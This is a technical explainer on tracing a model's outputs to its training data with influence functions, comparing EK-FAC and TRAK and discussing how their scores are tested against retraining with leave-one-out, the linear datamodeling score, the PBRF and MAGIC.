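# EK-FAC and TRAK: two approximations for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data

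## What a training example's influence is, and why it has to be approximated

Training-data attribution scores each example in a model's training set by its effect on one chosen output of the model. The output belongs to a query, such as a test image with its label or a completion written by a language model. Developers use the scores to find mislabelled examples and to trace errors to the data that caused them. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) and TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) are two ways of computing such scores for large neural networks. Both estimate the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s for models with few parameters and which nobody can compute exactly for a network with a billion parameters.

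Influence scores can help explain a model's mistakes. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trained a logistic regression on data from about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. Before training, they removed 20 of the 24 young children from the data, leaving four, three of whom had returned. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. Its coefficients did little to explain why, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a child. When they computed influence scores for one misjudged child, the four training children ranked highest, with scores 30 to 40 times that of the next patient.

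### Leaving one example out

The simplest way to define the effect of a training example $z$ is to compare two models, one trained on all $n$ examples and one trained on all of them except $z$. The difference between their losses on the query is the leave-one-out effect of $z$, where the loss measures how badly a model fits an example.

Computing one such number takes a full training run, so scoring all $n$ examples takes $n$ runs. Retraining on random subsets and fitting a linear model to the results makes better use of each run, but it still takes many. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, used up to 300,000 trained networks when they applied this approach to CIFAR-10, a small image dataset. Training is also partly random, so two runs on the same data with different seeds give different networks. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity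 to this randomness among the weaknesses of leave-one-out as a target. *Concept Influence* (2026) places retraining at one end of a spectrum and gradient-based methods at the other. Gradient-based methods start from an existing model and estimate how its parameters would shift if one example counted slightly more or less.

### Deriving the influence function

Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on example $z$. Training looks for the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss. Now give one example $z$ an extra weight $\varepsilon$:

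$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)+\varepsilon\,L(z,\theta)$$

At $\varepsilon=0$ this is ordinary training. At $\varepsilon=-1/n$ the extra term cancels the share that $z$ had in the average, which amounts to removing it. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every $\varepsilon$

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla L(z_i,\theta(\varepsilon))+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta(\varepsilon))=0.$$

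Differentiate this condition with respect to $\varepsilon$ and set $\varepsilon=0$. The sum yields the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, multiplied by the rate at which the parameters move. The second term yields the gradient of $z$ alone, because everything else in it still carries a factor $\varepsilon$. Hence

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla L(z,\theta^*)=0,\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

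Removal is a step of $-1/n$ along this line. The two minus signs cancel, and the parameters change by roughly $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$. The chain rule carries the change over to the loss on a query $q$:

$$L(q,\theta_{-z})-L(q,\theta^*)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q,\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

The factor $1/n$ is the same for every training example, so it is usually dropped. The influence score of $z$ on $q$ is then the query gradient times the inverse curvature times the training gradient. A positive score means that removing $z$ would raise the loss on the query, so $z$ helps the model on that query. A negative score means that removing $z$ would lower the loss, so $z$ is harmful there.

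Published formulas differ in sign and scaling. Sindlinger and colleagues use the sign given here, while Koh and Liang define influence by adding weight to an example, which puts a minus sign in front and reverses the meaning of every score. Formulas that use the Hessian of the summed loss instead of the average loss absorb the factor $1/n$ into the matrix.

The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum and that $H$ has an inverse. It also treats removing an example entirely as if it were an infinitesimal change, which causes a visible error even in the simplest model.

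### A worked example: the mean of four numbers

Take the data 1, 2, 3 and 6, and a model that always predicts its single parameter $\theta$. With the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-x)^2$, the best value of $\theta$ is the mean, 3. The gradient for a data point $x$ is $\theta-x$ and the second derivative is 1, so $H=1$.

Removing the 6 leaves 1, 2 and 3, whose mean is 2. The true change is $-1$. The influence function predicts $\frac{1}{4}(3-6)=-0.75$.

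The estimate has the right direction but is a quarter too small, because the formula divides by four points although only three remain. Statisticians correct for this with the leverage of a data point, which is how much the model's fitted value for that point changes per unit change in the point's own value. If the 6 became a 7, the mean would rise by $1/4$, so the leverage of that point is $1/4$. Dividing the estimate by one minus the leverage gives $-0.75/(1-1/4)=-1$, which is the exact change in the mean.

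| Point removed | New mean | True change | Influence estimate | Estimate ÷ (1 − leverage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | +0.67 | +0.50 | +0.67 |
| 2 | 3.33 | +0.33 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.00 | −1.00 | −0.75 | −1.00 |

All four points have the same leverage, so all the estimates fall short by the same factor and their order is correct.

A query adds a second source of error. Suppose the query is the number 5. Its loss is 2 under the full model and 4.5 after the 6 is removed, a rise of 2.5. The query gradient is $3-5=-2$, and multiplying it by the estimated change in the mean gives an estimated rise of $(-2)(-0.75)=1.5$. The estimate is correctly positive, because the 6 had moved the mean towards 5. The leverage correction raises the estimate to 2. The remaining 0.5 comes from the curvature of the query's loss, which a first-order estimate leaves out.

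In ordinary linear regression, the leverages of all the data points add up to the number of parameters, so the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. This is negligible with ten parameters and a million examples, but not when the two numbers are close. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, tested how leverage affects influence estimates on five classification datasets of images, emails and sounds. They fitted logistic regressions, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, refitted, and compared the real changes with the predicted ones. Plain influence estimates typically underestimated the real change, while estimates corrected for leverage were close to it. On a set of 1,800 dog and fish images with 2,048 features each, the uncorrected estimates became accurate only under strong regularization, a penalty on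 large parameters that also lowers leverage.

Park and colleagues started from a formula with the same denominator but dropped it after finding that it made little difference to TRAK's scores. This need not contradict Rubinstein and Hopkins's finding, because they compared sizes, whereas Park and colleagues judged scores by their rank correlation with the outputs of retrained models. An error common to all examples does not change a ranking, though leverages that vary widely between examples could.

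### What the exact formula costs

The mean has one parameter, so its Hessian is a single number. A model with $p$ parameters has a $p\times p$ Hessian. Koh and Liang's classifier for handwritten digits had 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian had about 61 million entries, which any laptop can hold. With a billion parameters, the Hessian has $10^{18}$ entries and takes up four million terabytes at four bytes per entry. Inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations, or $10^{27}$ in this case.

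An iterative solver can compute $H^{-1}\nabla L(q)$ without writing the matrix down. It multiplies the Hessians of individual examples by vectors many times, and each product takes about as much computation as a gradient. Koh and Liang used this method. But the solver has to start afresh for each query, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, note that accurate answers often take thousands of iterations. Before their work, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were vision networks with 300 million parameters.

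The gradients also take a lot of computation and storage. Attribution needs a separate gradient for every training example, whereas ordinary training needs only their sum over each batch. For a model with a billion parameters, each gradient takes up four gigabytes, so storing them for a million examples would take four petabytes. Because there are usually few queries and very many training examples, it helps somewhat to multiply each query gradient by the inverse matrix once, then take the dot product of the result with each training gradient as it is computed. This avoids an inverse calculation for each training example, but all the training gradients still have to be computed, and computed again for the next batch of queries unless they are small enough to store.

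### Replacing the Hessian

Developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and large networks have many directions in which the parameters can move without changing the training loss. As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, the Hessian of such a model, besides being very large, is often singular, meaning it has no inverse, or has negative eigenvalues. Multiplying a gradient by the inverse Hessian reverses the sign of the gradient's component along any eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue.

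The usual substitute is the Gauss-Newton matrix. Suppose the loss depends on the parameters only through one network output $f(\theta)$, so that $L=\ell(f(\theta))$. Differentiating twice gives two terms:

$$\nabla^2L=\ell''(f)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^{\top}+\ell'(f)\,\nabla^2 f$$

The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ keeps the first term, averaged over the training set, and drops the second, which *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) describes as harder to compute. If the network were linear in its parameters, the second term would be zero and $G$ would equal the Hessian, so using $G$ amounts to treating the network as linear around its trained parameters. The common losses are convex in the network's output, so $\ell''$ and the eigenvalues of $G$ are never negative. Papers often still call $G$ the "Hessian", as *Better Training Data Attribution via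 Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) does explicitly.

For models that output probabilities through a softmax, including language models, $G$ is the same matrix as the Fisher information matrix, which is the average of $\nabla\log p(y)\,\nabla\log p(y)^{\top}$ over labels $y$ drawn from the model's own predictions. A two-class model that gives probability $p$ to the first class illustrates why. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the output $f$ is $1-p$ if the first class is drawn and $-p$ if the second is. The expected square is $p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$, which equals $\ell''$. The equality is useful because it turns a matrix of second derivatives into an average over gradients, which backpropagation supplies.

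The true Fisher uses labels drawn from the model's own predictions. Using the labels in the training set instead produces a different matrix, the "empirical Fisher". If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the true Fisher weights that example by $0.99\times0.01=0.0099$ and the empirical one by $0.01^2=0.0001$, which is 99 times less. Grosse and colleagues warn against using the empirical Fisher, but Sindlinger and colleagues point out that TrackStar, another attribution method for language models, builds its matrix from observed labels.

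### Damping, and the case with no curvature

$G$ has no negative eigenvalues, but some can be zero, in which case it still has no inverse. Damping solves this by replacing $G$ with $G+\lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which adds a positive number $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue before inversion. Koh and Liang observe that this is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. They used $\lambda=0.01$ for a small convolutional network that had not converged, and their predictions for its 100 most influential examples still correlated at 0.86 with the changes after retraining. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) derives the same term differently, as the strength of a pull that keeps the parameters near their trained values.

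Replacing the matrix with the identity ignores curvature and reduces the score to the gradient dot product, $\nabla L(q)^{\top}\nabla L(z)$. One small step of gradient descent on $z$ lowers the loss on $q$ by the step size times this dot product. This score takes by far the least computation, but it can mislead. Koh and Liang tried it on a logistic regression that separates handwritten ones from sevens. Because pixel values are never negative, without the inverse Hessian every training image with the query's label appeared helpful and every image with the other label appeared harmful. In fact, many images with the same label were harmful.

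A model with two parameters shows how the inverse matrix can change the ranking of training examples and how damping can undo that change. Let the curvature be 100 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, and let the query gradient be $(1,1)$. Example A has the gradient $(10,0)$ and example B has $(0,1)$, so their dot products with the query gradient are 10 and 1. Dividing by the curvature reverses the order, giving $10/100=0.1$ for A and 1 for B. B has the smaller gradient but moves the model further, because the training loss curves much less in its direction. With damping, the scores become $10/(100+\lambda)$ and $1/(1+\lambda)$, which are equal at $\lambda=10$. Above that value, A leads again. Heavy damping therefore restores the dot-product ranking, while very light damping lets the flattest and least reliable directions dominate. This makes the choice of $\lambda$ a modelling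 decision, even though damping is introduced to fix a numerical problem.

### Two routes to one expression

The idea is older than its use in machine learning. Jaeckel described a close relative, the infinitesimal jackknife, in 1972. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) used essentially the first derivative of an estimator to study how robust it is to small disturbances. Cook and Weisberg developed a diagnostic for regression based on deleting data points; one of their examples, from 1980, has 24 observations and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang brought the method to deep learning in 2017.

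The matrix approximation came from optimization, where some methods multiply each gradient by an inverse curvature matrix to choose a better training step. Computing influence requires the same product. Martens and Grosse introduced K-FAC for optimization in 2015, approximating the curvature of each layer by a Kronecker product of two small matrices. George and colleagues corrected the approximation's eigenvalues in 2018 to produce EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues used in 2023 to compute influence in language models of up to 52 billion parameters. The method suits attribution rather well because inverting the factors, which adds substantial computation to an optimizer, is done only once and the result is reused for every query.

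TRAK appeared in the same year. Park and colleagues reached it through a 1981 formula of Pregibon's for logistic regression, by treating a trained network as a linear model whose inputs are its gradients. They remark that one can equally derive their single-model score as an influence function with Gauss-Newton curvature, and *Traceprop* (2026) describes TRAK in those terms, as an approximation to Koh and Liang's formula. Up to constant factors, then, both methods aim at

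$$\nabla L(q)^{\top}\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

EK-FAC leaves the gradients at full length and replaces $G$ with a structured matrix that takes little compute to invert. TRAK multiplies every gradient by a random matrix, which shortens it from perhaps billions of numbers to a few thousand, and builds the curvature matrix from the shortened gradients. At a length of 4,000, the curvature matrix has 16 million entries, fewer than Koh and Liang's digit classifier needed. TRAK's published formula also sets $\lambda$ to zero and averages the scores over several trained models. The two ideas can be combined, and Sindlinger and colleagues do so by running K-FAC on shortened gradients.

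## How estimates are checked against retraining

The influence function rests on assumptions that large networks violate, so only experiments can show whether its scores predict anything. Researchers remove some of the training data, train again, and compare the new output on a query with the output predicted from the scores. They must choose how many examples to remove, how to pick them, whether to retrain from random weights or continue from the trained ones, how many runs to average, and how to measure agreement. Influence functions have looked excellent in some tests and useless in others, partly because researchers made these choices differently.

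### Removing one example

The most direct test is to remove a single example and retrain. The effect of removing it is usually tiny compared with the differences that random initial weights and data order cause between runs. Suppose removing the example shifts the average output by $\delta$, and the output varies between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $R$ runs on each dataset, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/R}$. For $\delta$ to be twice that, $R$ must be $8(\sigma/\delta)^2$. If $\delta$ is a tenth of $\sigma$, that means 800 runs with the example and 800 without it.

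Early tests on deep networks used far fewer runs. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, removed one example at a time and continued training from the existing weights, usually for a small fraction of the original run. They then compared the rankings of the estimated and actual effects using Spearman correlation. For a small network trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, the correlation was 0.97 when training included weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 when it did not. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. For ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million parameters, the correlation on the hardest query was 0.22 on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 0.36 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, it was below 0.15 for both queries they tried. Weight decay,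 which had raised the correlation on Iris, lowered it from 0.69 to 0.42 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

Some of this may be because retraining without a single image is a poor test. When Basu and colleagues trained the ImageNet model for two more passes through the complete data, the loss on one query fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. They pointed out that such shifts can be larger than the effect of removing one image, and suggested removing groups instead. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues later re-examined the experiments, including their metrics and procedures, in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023).

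*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats a training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, and studies how removing data changes that distribution. The researchers removed single examples from the training data of a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, and retrained it many times. For individual runs, the correlation between predictions and retraining results was near zero. When they averaged over seeds before comparing, it rose towards 0.9 as the number of seeds reached the hundreds. The original and retrained models used independent seeds, so the result did not depend on matching the runs.

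The effect of one example is therefore measurable, at least in a small network. The predictions in that experiment came from unrolled differentiation, which follows an example's effect through every training step. The result does not show that EK-FAC or TRAK would do as well. Random seeds also cannot explain all of the earlier failures. In the Iris experiments, Basu and colleagues used the whole dataset at every step and restarted from the trained weights, which leaves almost no randomness, and the correlation still fell to 0.51 without weight decay.

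### Removing many examples at once

Removing a group of examples produces a larger effect than removing one, with the same noise. If the effects of $n$ examples are additive, the output's spread across random halves of the training set is about $\sqrt{n}/2$ times that of the single-example effects. For 50,000 examples, this factor is 112. The number of runs needed to reach a given signal-to-noise ratio falls with the square of the factor, so removing groups takes about 12,500 times fewer runs.

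Influence functions estimate the effect of a small change, but removing a group is a large one. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how much this matters for logistic regression, which has a single best solution and therefore no seed noise. On each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. To make the test hard, they built many of the groups from related examples, such as clusters of similar examples or those with the highest scores for one query. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99.

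The predicted sizes of the effects were much less accurate. They were usually smaller than the real effects, except for groups whose removal lowered the query's loss. Recomputing the Hessian without the removed group brought the estimates close to the real effects, so most of the error came from using a Hessian that still included the group. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which the correlation between predicted and real effects does not hold, and concluded that it depends on properties of real datasets that they could not fully identify.

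Estimates were less accurate for deep networks in a preliminary test by Basu and colleagues, who removed groups from the training data of a ResNet-18. The correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.21 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. Removing larger groups strengthens the signal but does not make a poor estimate accurate.

### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues combined group removal with averaging over seeds in the linear datamodeling score (LDS), now a common measure of attribution methods. Suppose that a method gives training example $i$ the score $\tau_i$ for a query $q$. The predicted output of a model trained on a subset $S$ is the sum of the scores of the examples in $S$. Given $m$ random subsets of equal size, the LDS is the Spearman correlation $\rho$ between the predicted and the actual outputs:

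$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\left(\Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m},\;\Big\{f(q;\theta(S_j))\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\right)$$

Here $\theta(S_j)$ is the parameters after training on $S_j$, and $f$ is the output. Adding scores is consistent with the influence function, because a first-order estimate of the effect of removing two examples is the sum of the estimates for removing each one. The output should be a quantity that rises as the model improves, such as the log-odds of the correct label, so that helpful examples have positive scores. If the output is a loss, the signs need to be reversed.

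To test TRAK, Park and colleagues drew 100 random subsets, each half the size of the training set, and trained five models on each, making 500 models in all. For each of 2,000 test examples, they averaged the outputs of the five models for each subset, then computed the rank correlation between these averages and TRAK's predictions across the 100 subsets. They reported the average correlation over the test examples. They used the same 500 models for every test example and every attribution method they compared.

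A case with four training examples shows the calculation. Let their scores be 3, 1, 0 and −2.

| Subset | Predicted output | Predicted rank | Retrained output | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| {1, 3} | 3 + 0 = 3 | 2 | 2.2 | 1 |
| {2, 4} | 1 − 2 = −1 | 3 | 0.5 | 4 |
| {3, 4} | 0 − 2 = −2 | 4 | 0.7 | 3 |

Each subset's two ranks differ by 1, so the squared differences add up to 4. With four subsets and no ties, the Spearman correlation is $1-6\times4/(4\times(4^2-1))=0.6$. The scores correctly separate the two subsets that contain example 1 from the two that do not, but they reverse the order within each pair. The outputs in each reversed pair are only 0.2 apart, and the Pearson correlation, which takes distances into account, is 0.95.

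Averaging five models per subset reduces the seed noise but doesn't remove it. If seeds contribute as much variance to a single run as the choice of subset does, a method that perfectly predicted the expected output for every subset would have a Pearson correlation of $\sqrt{1/2}=0.71$ with single runs and $\sqrt{1/1.2}=0.91$ with averages of five. The maximum LDS is therefore below 1 and depends on the number of seeds, and scores from experiments with different numbers of seeds or different subset sizes are not directly comparable.

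Datamodels, which Ilyas, Park and colleagues introduced in 2022, come closest to that ceiling because they are optimized for the test itself. Their scores are the coefficients of a sparse linear model fitted to the outputs of retrained networks. Park and colleagues call this method an "oracle" for the LDS, but it needs so many training runs that it serves mainly as a reference for methods that need less computation, such as TRAK, whose scores correlate with those of datamodels.

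### What the LDS cannot show

The LDS depends only on how the scores are ranked, so multiplying every score by 100 leaves it unchanged. It therefore doesn't measure errors of scale, and curvature approximations such as K-FAC often misjudge the size of an effect by a large factor. Mlodozeniec and colleagues corrected EK-FAC's scale without retraining, by comparing its inverse with exact products of the Hessian and training gradients. The correction didn't change the LDS, but only the rescaled scores gave plausible predictions of how the outputs would shift.

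A high LDS is also weak evidence that any single example's score is accurate. Suppose the effects of 50,000 training examples add up, and a method scores all but one of them perfectly. The remaining example has no effect, but the method gives it a score ten times the standard deviation of the others, enough to put it at the top of most rankings. Across random halves of the data, this error lowers the correlation between predicted and actual outputs only from 1 to about 0.999. Someone using the method to find the most influential document for a query would see the wrong one first.

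Effects that are not additive cause a different problem. Suppose two training images are identical and a model needs at least one of them to classify a query correctly. Removing either image changes nothing, so both have a leave-one-out effect of zero, yet removing both causes an error. If the output is 1 when at least one copy is present and 0 otherwise, no additive scores can reproduce the output for all four combinations of present and absent copies. The additive scores that best fit random half-size subsets give each copy 0.5. Those scores are right for the LDS, but they wrongly predict that deleting just one copy lowers the output by 0.5.

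The LDS also compares only average outputs, so it doesn't measure how data changes the variation between training runs. In a one-dimensional regression, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made it far less certain. They then ranked subsets of two real datasets, once by their effect on the mean and once by their effect on the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by 8% on the concrete data and 11% on MNIST, about what chance would produce. They recommend replacing the difference in means with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution of outputs into the other.

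### A target other than retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, gave a different explanation for the poor match with retraining. They argued that influence functions, as computed in practice for neural networks, estimate a quantity they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) rather than the result of retraining. The PBRF is the result of adjusting an already trained model to the removal of one example while keeping the model close to its current weights and outputs.

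Let $\theta^s$ be the trained weights, which need not be at a minimum, and let $f(\theta,x_i)$ be the model's output on training input $x_i$. With the earlier convention that $\varepsilon=-1/n$ removes example $z$, the PBRF is

$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\theta^s,x_i)\big)+\varepsilon\,L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2.$$

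The last term penalises changes in the weights, and the first penalises changes in the outputs. The output penalty uses the Bregman divergence $D_i(y,y')=\ell_i(y)-\ell_i(y')-\ell_i'(y')(y-y')$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ as a function of the output. It is the difference between the loss at $y$ and a straight-line extrapolation from $y'$. For the squared loss $\frac{1}{2}(y-t)^2$ it equals $\frac{1}{2}(y-y')^2$, which has the model's own earlier output $y'$ in place of the label $t$.

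At $\varepsilon=0$ both penalties are zero at $\theta^s$ and cannot be lower, so the trained weights are optimal for this objective even if training stopped early. The divergence also has zero slope at that point. In the two-term formula for the Hessian, the term containing the first derivative of the loss therefore vanishes, leaving the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$. Differentiating the optimum with respect to $\varepsilon$, as in the derivation of the influence function, gives

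$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s).$$

EK-FAC and TRAK thus approximate a first-order estimate of the PBRF. This estimate does not require a convex training loss or a finished training run.

An unfinished training run distorts the comparison with retraining. Suppose a model that predicts a single number is trained on 1, 2, 3 and 6, and stops at 2.5 before reaching the mean of 3. Retraining to the end without the 6 gives 2, a change of −0.5. But finishing training on all four numbers would have raised the prediction by 0.5, so removing the 6 accounts for a change of −1. With $\lambda=0$, the PBRF moves from 2.5 to 1.33, a change of −1.17, and the influence formula gives $\frac{1}{4}(2.5-6)=-0.875$. Neither estimate includes the upward shift from extra training.

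### Five sources of disagreement

Bae and colleagues went from full retraining to the influence estimate in five steps and measured how much the model's outputs changed at each.

| Source | What changes at this step |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining begins from the trained weights instead of the original random ones |
| Proximity gap | Damping adds a penalty for moving away from the trained weights |
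| Non-convergence gap | The objective preserves current outputs instead of fitting the labels further, which gives the PBRF |
| Linearization error | A first-order estimate replaces the PBRF |
| Solver error | An iterative method approximates the product with the inverse matrix |

The experiments covered models ranging from logistic regression to a two-layer transformer, with 20 random examples deleted in turn from each training set. All five differences were small for logistic regression. For the neural networks, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the disagreement, while linearization and solver errors were at least ten times smaller in most cases. Non-convergence was the largest source for the transformer, a language model that was trained for only 10 epochs to avoid overfitting.

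For five networks trained on MNIST, influence estimates had Spearman correlations between −0.08 and 0.12 with the actual changes in test loss after retraining from scratch, and between −0.51 and 0.58 after retraining from the trained weights. Correlations with the PBRF were between 0.52 and 0.99. Each correlation is rough because it is based on only twenty deletions per network, but the difference between the targets is large.

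### Whether the PBRF is a fair target

Bae and colleagues defend the PBRF partly on practical grounds. A developer trying to improve how the curvature matrix is inverted needs a target that makes the improvement measurable, and larger differences obscure it when estimates are compared with retraining. The PBRF is also easier to compute, because optimization starts from the trained model. They argue that common uses of influence scores, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not require an exact match with retraining, and that the effect of further training is a nuisance in any case. Grosse and colleagues used the PBRF as the target for their EK-FAC estimates in language models. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses it as the reference for group effects, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as a classical response to the poor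 results of the original influence function.

The objection is that the PBRF shares the estimate's assumptions, since both start from the same weights and use the same damping. As the damping $\lambda$ grows, both shrink towards a tiny step along the gradient of the removed example, so they agree almost perfectly while their connection with retraining disappears. Bae and colleagues observed part of this effect when more damping lowered the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. A high correlation with the PBRF shows that a method computed its formula well, but not whether the formula describes how the training data affected the model.

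Mlodozeniec and colleagues still aim to predict the result of retraining, but they justify influence functions through unrolled differentiation. In this method, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the accumulated effect $r$ of removing an example $z$ by $I-\eta H$ and adds $\eta\nabla L(z)$. The effect stops changing when $Hr=\nabla L(z)$, which is the influence function's equation. They proved that unrolled differentiation also approaches this limit for non-convex losses, except for a component in directions where the loss is flat, under conditions that include sufficiently fast convergence to a local minimum. On the concrete data, the predictions of unrolled differentiation and influence functions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training.

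Their results also cast doubt on part of the case for the PBRF. Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with individual retraining runs, so some of the low correlation could be noise rather than a sign that the estimates measure something other than the effect of retraining. Both explanations can be partly true. The PBRF is a good test of a curvature approximation or a solver, but showing that a model would have behaved differently without certain documents requires evidence from retraining, averaged over enough seeds.

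### Fixing the seed and differentiating through training

Seed noise disappears if every run uses the same initial weights and the same order of data. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, call this single-model attribution, because the goal is to predict how one particular model would have turned out if trained on different data. A method could in principle predict every output perfectly in this setting, which makes it useful for finding the limits of first-order estimates.

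MAGIC computes the influence function exactly, as the derivative of the final output with respect to the weight of each training example. It starts with the gradient of the query's loss at the final parameters and works backwards through the training run. At each step it reloads the model's state and the batch of data, works out how a small change in each example's weight would have altered that update, and passes the gradient back to the step before. An example's score is the sum of its contributions over all the steps. The method doesn't require inverting a Hessian or assuming that training reached a minimum.

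Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10 and retrained a ResNet-9, a small image network, with the random seed fixed. MAGIC's predictions had an LDS of 0.96, against about 0.25 for existing methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, whereas the other methods' predictions were off by orders of magnitude. Its accuracy declined as the share of data removed rose to 20%, as expected of a straight-line estimate extended further from its starting point.

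These figures are not comparable with an LDS from Park and colleagues' protocol, which removes half the data and averages over seeds. TRAK is at a disadvantage when predicting one fixed run because it estimates average behaviour across models. Still, MAGIC is also a first-order method, so its near-perfect scores imply that, for small removals, most of the error in other methods comes from how they approximate the derivative rather than from using one.

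For each query, MAGIC takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one A100 graphics processor for CIFAR-10. TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC for a single query, but their running time hardly grows as queries are added. Running MAGIC on the 2,000 queries in Park and colleagues' test would take as much computation as 6,000 to 10,000 training runs, far more than the 500 runs used for the test itself.

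MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that running a few hundred ordinary steps before the measured part of training is often enough to make that part smooth, but the scores then leave out what the model learned from the data in those steps.

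## Computing influence with EK-FAC, step by step

To score training examples for a query, EK-FAC needs the product of the query gradient and the inverse of $G+\lambda I$. It approximates $G$ for each layer with a matrix whose eigenvectors take little memory to store. Fitting this matrix takes two passes over a sample of the training data. After that, each query needs only a few matrix multiplications per layer.

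| Step | What to compute | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sample labels | A label for each training input, drawn from the model's own output distribution | $G$ equals the Fisher matrix, as it does for softmax outputs |
| 2. Collect covariances | For each layer, $A$ from its inputs and $S$ from the gradients at its outputs | Layers are independent, and a layer's inputs are independent of its output gradients |
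| 3. Eigendecompose | The eigenvectors $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ | Products of these eigenvectors are the eigenvectors of the true curvature |
| 4. Re-estimate eigenvalues | The mean squared gradient along each eigenvector, $\Lambda$ | The eigenvectors from step 3 stay fixed |
| 5. Add damping | $\Lambda+\lambda$ | The parameters stay close to their trained values |
| 6. Apply the inverse | The query gradient divided by the damped curvature | Nothing new |
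| 7. Score | Dot products with the training gradients | A first-order estimate is good enough |

### Sampling labels

For each input in the sample, we run the model forward, draw a label at random from its output probabilities, and backpropagate the loss on that label. Grosse and colleagues call these gradients pseudo-gradients because they differ from the gradients used in training. The average outer product of the pseudo-gradients is the Fisher matrix, which equals $G$ for a softmax model. One draw per input gives an unbiased estimate, and adding inputs makes it less noisy.

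For a language model, the input is the real training text, and a label for the next token is sampled separately at each position. The sampled tokens are not fed back into the text. Grosse and colleagues point out that the loss must be summed over tokens because the Fisher matrix equals $G$ only for the sum, although training code often uses the mean.

Using the real labels would produce the empirical Fisher, which gives far too much weight to mislabelled examples. If a two-class model assigns the recorded label a probability of 0.01, the true Fisher weights the example by $0.01\times0.99=0.0099$ and the empirical Fisher by $0.99^2=0.98$, 99 times as much. The empirical Fisher then has high curvature along the gradients of mislabelled examples, so dividing by it shrinks their scores, even though developers often use attribution to find them.

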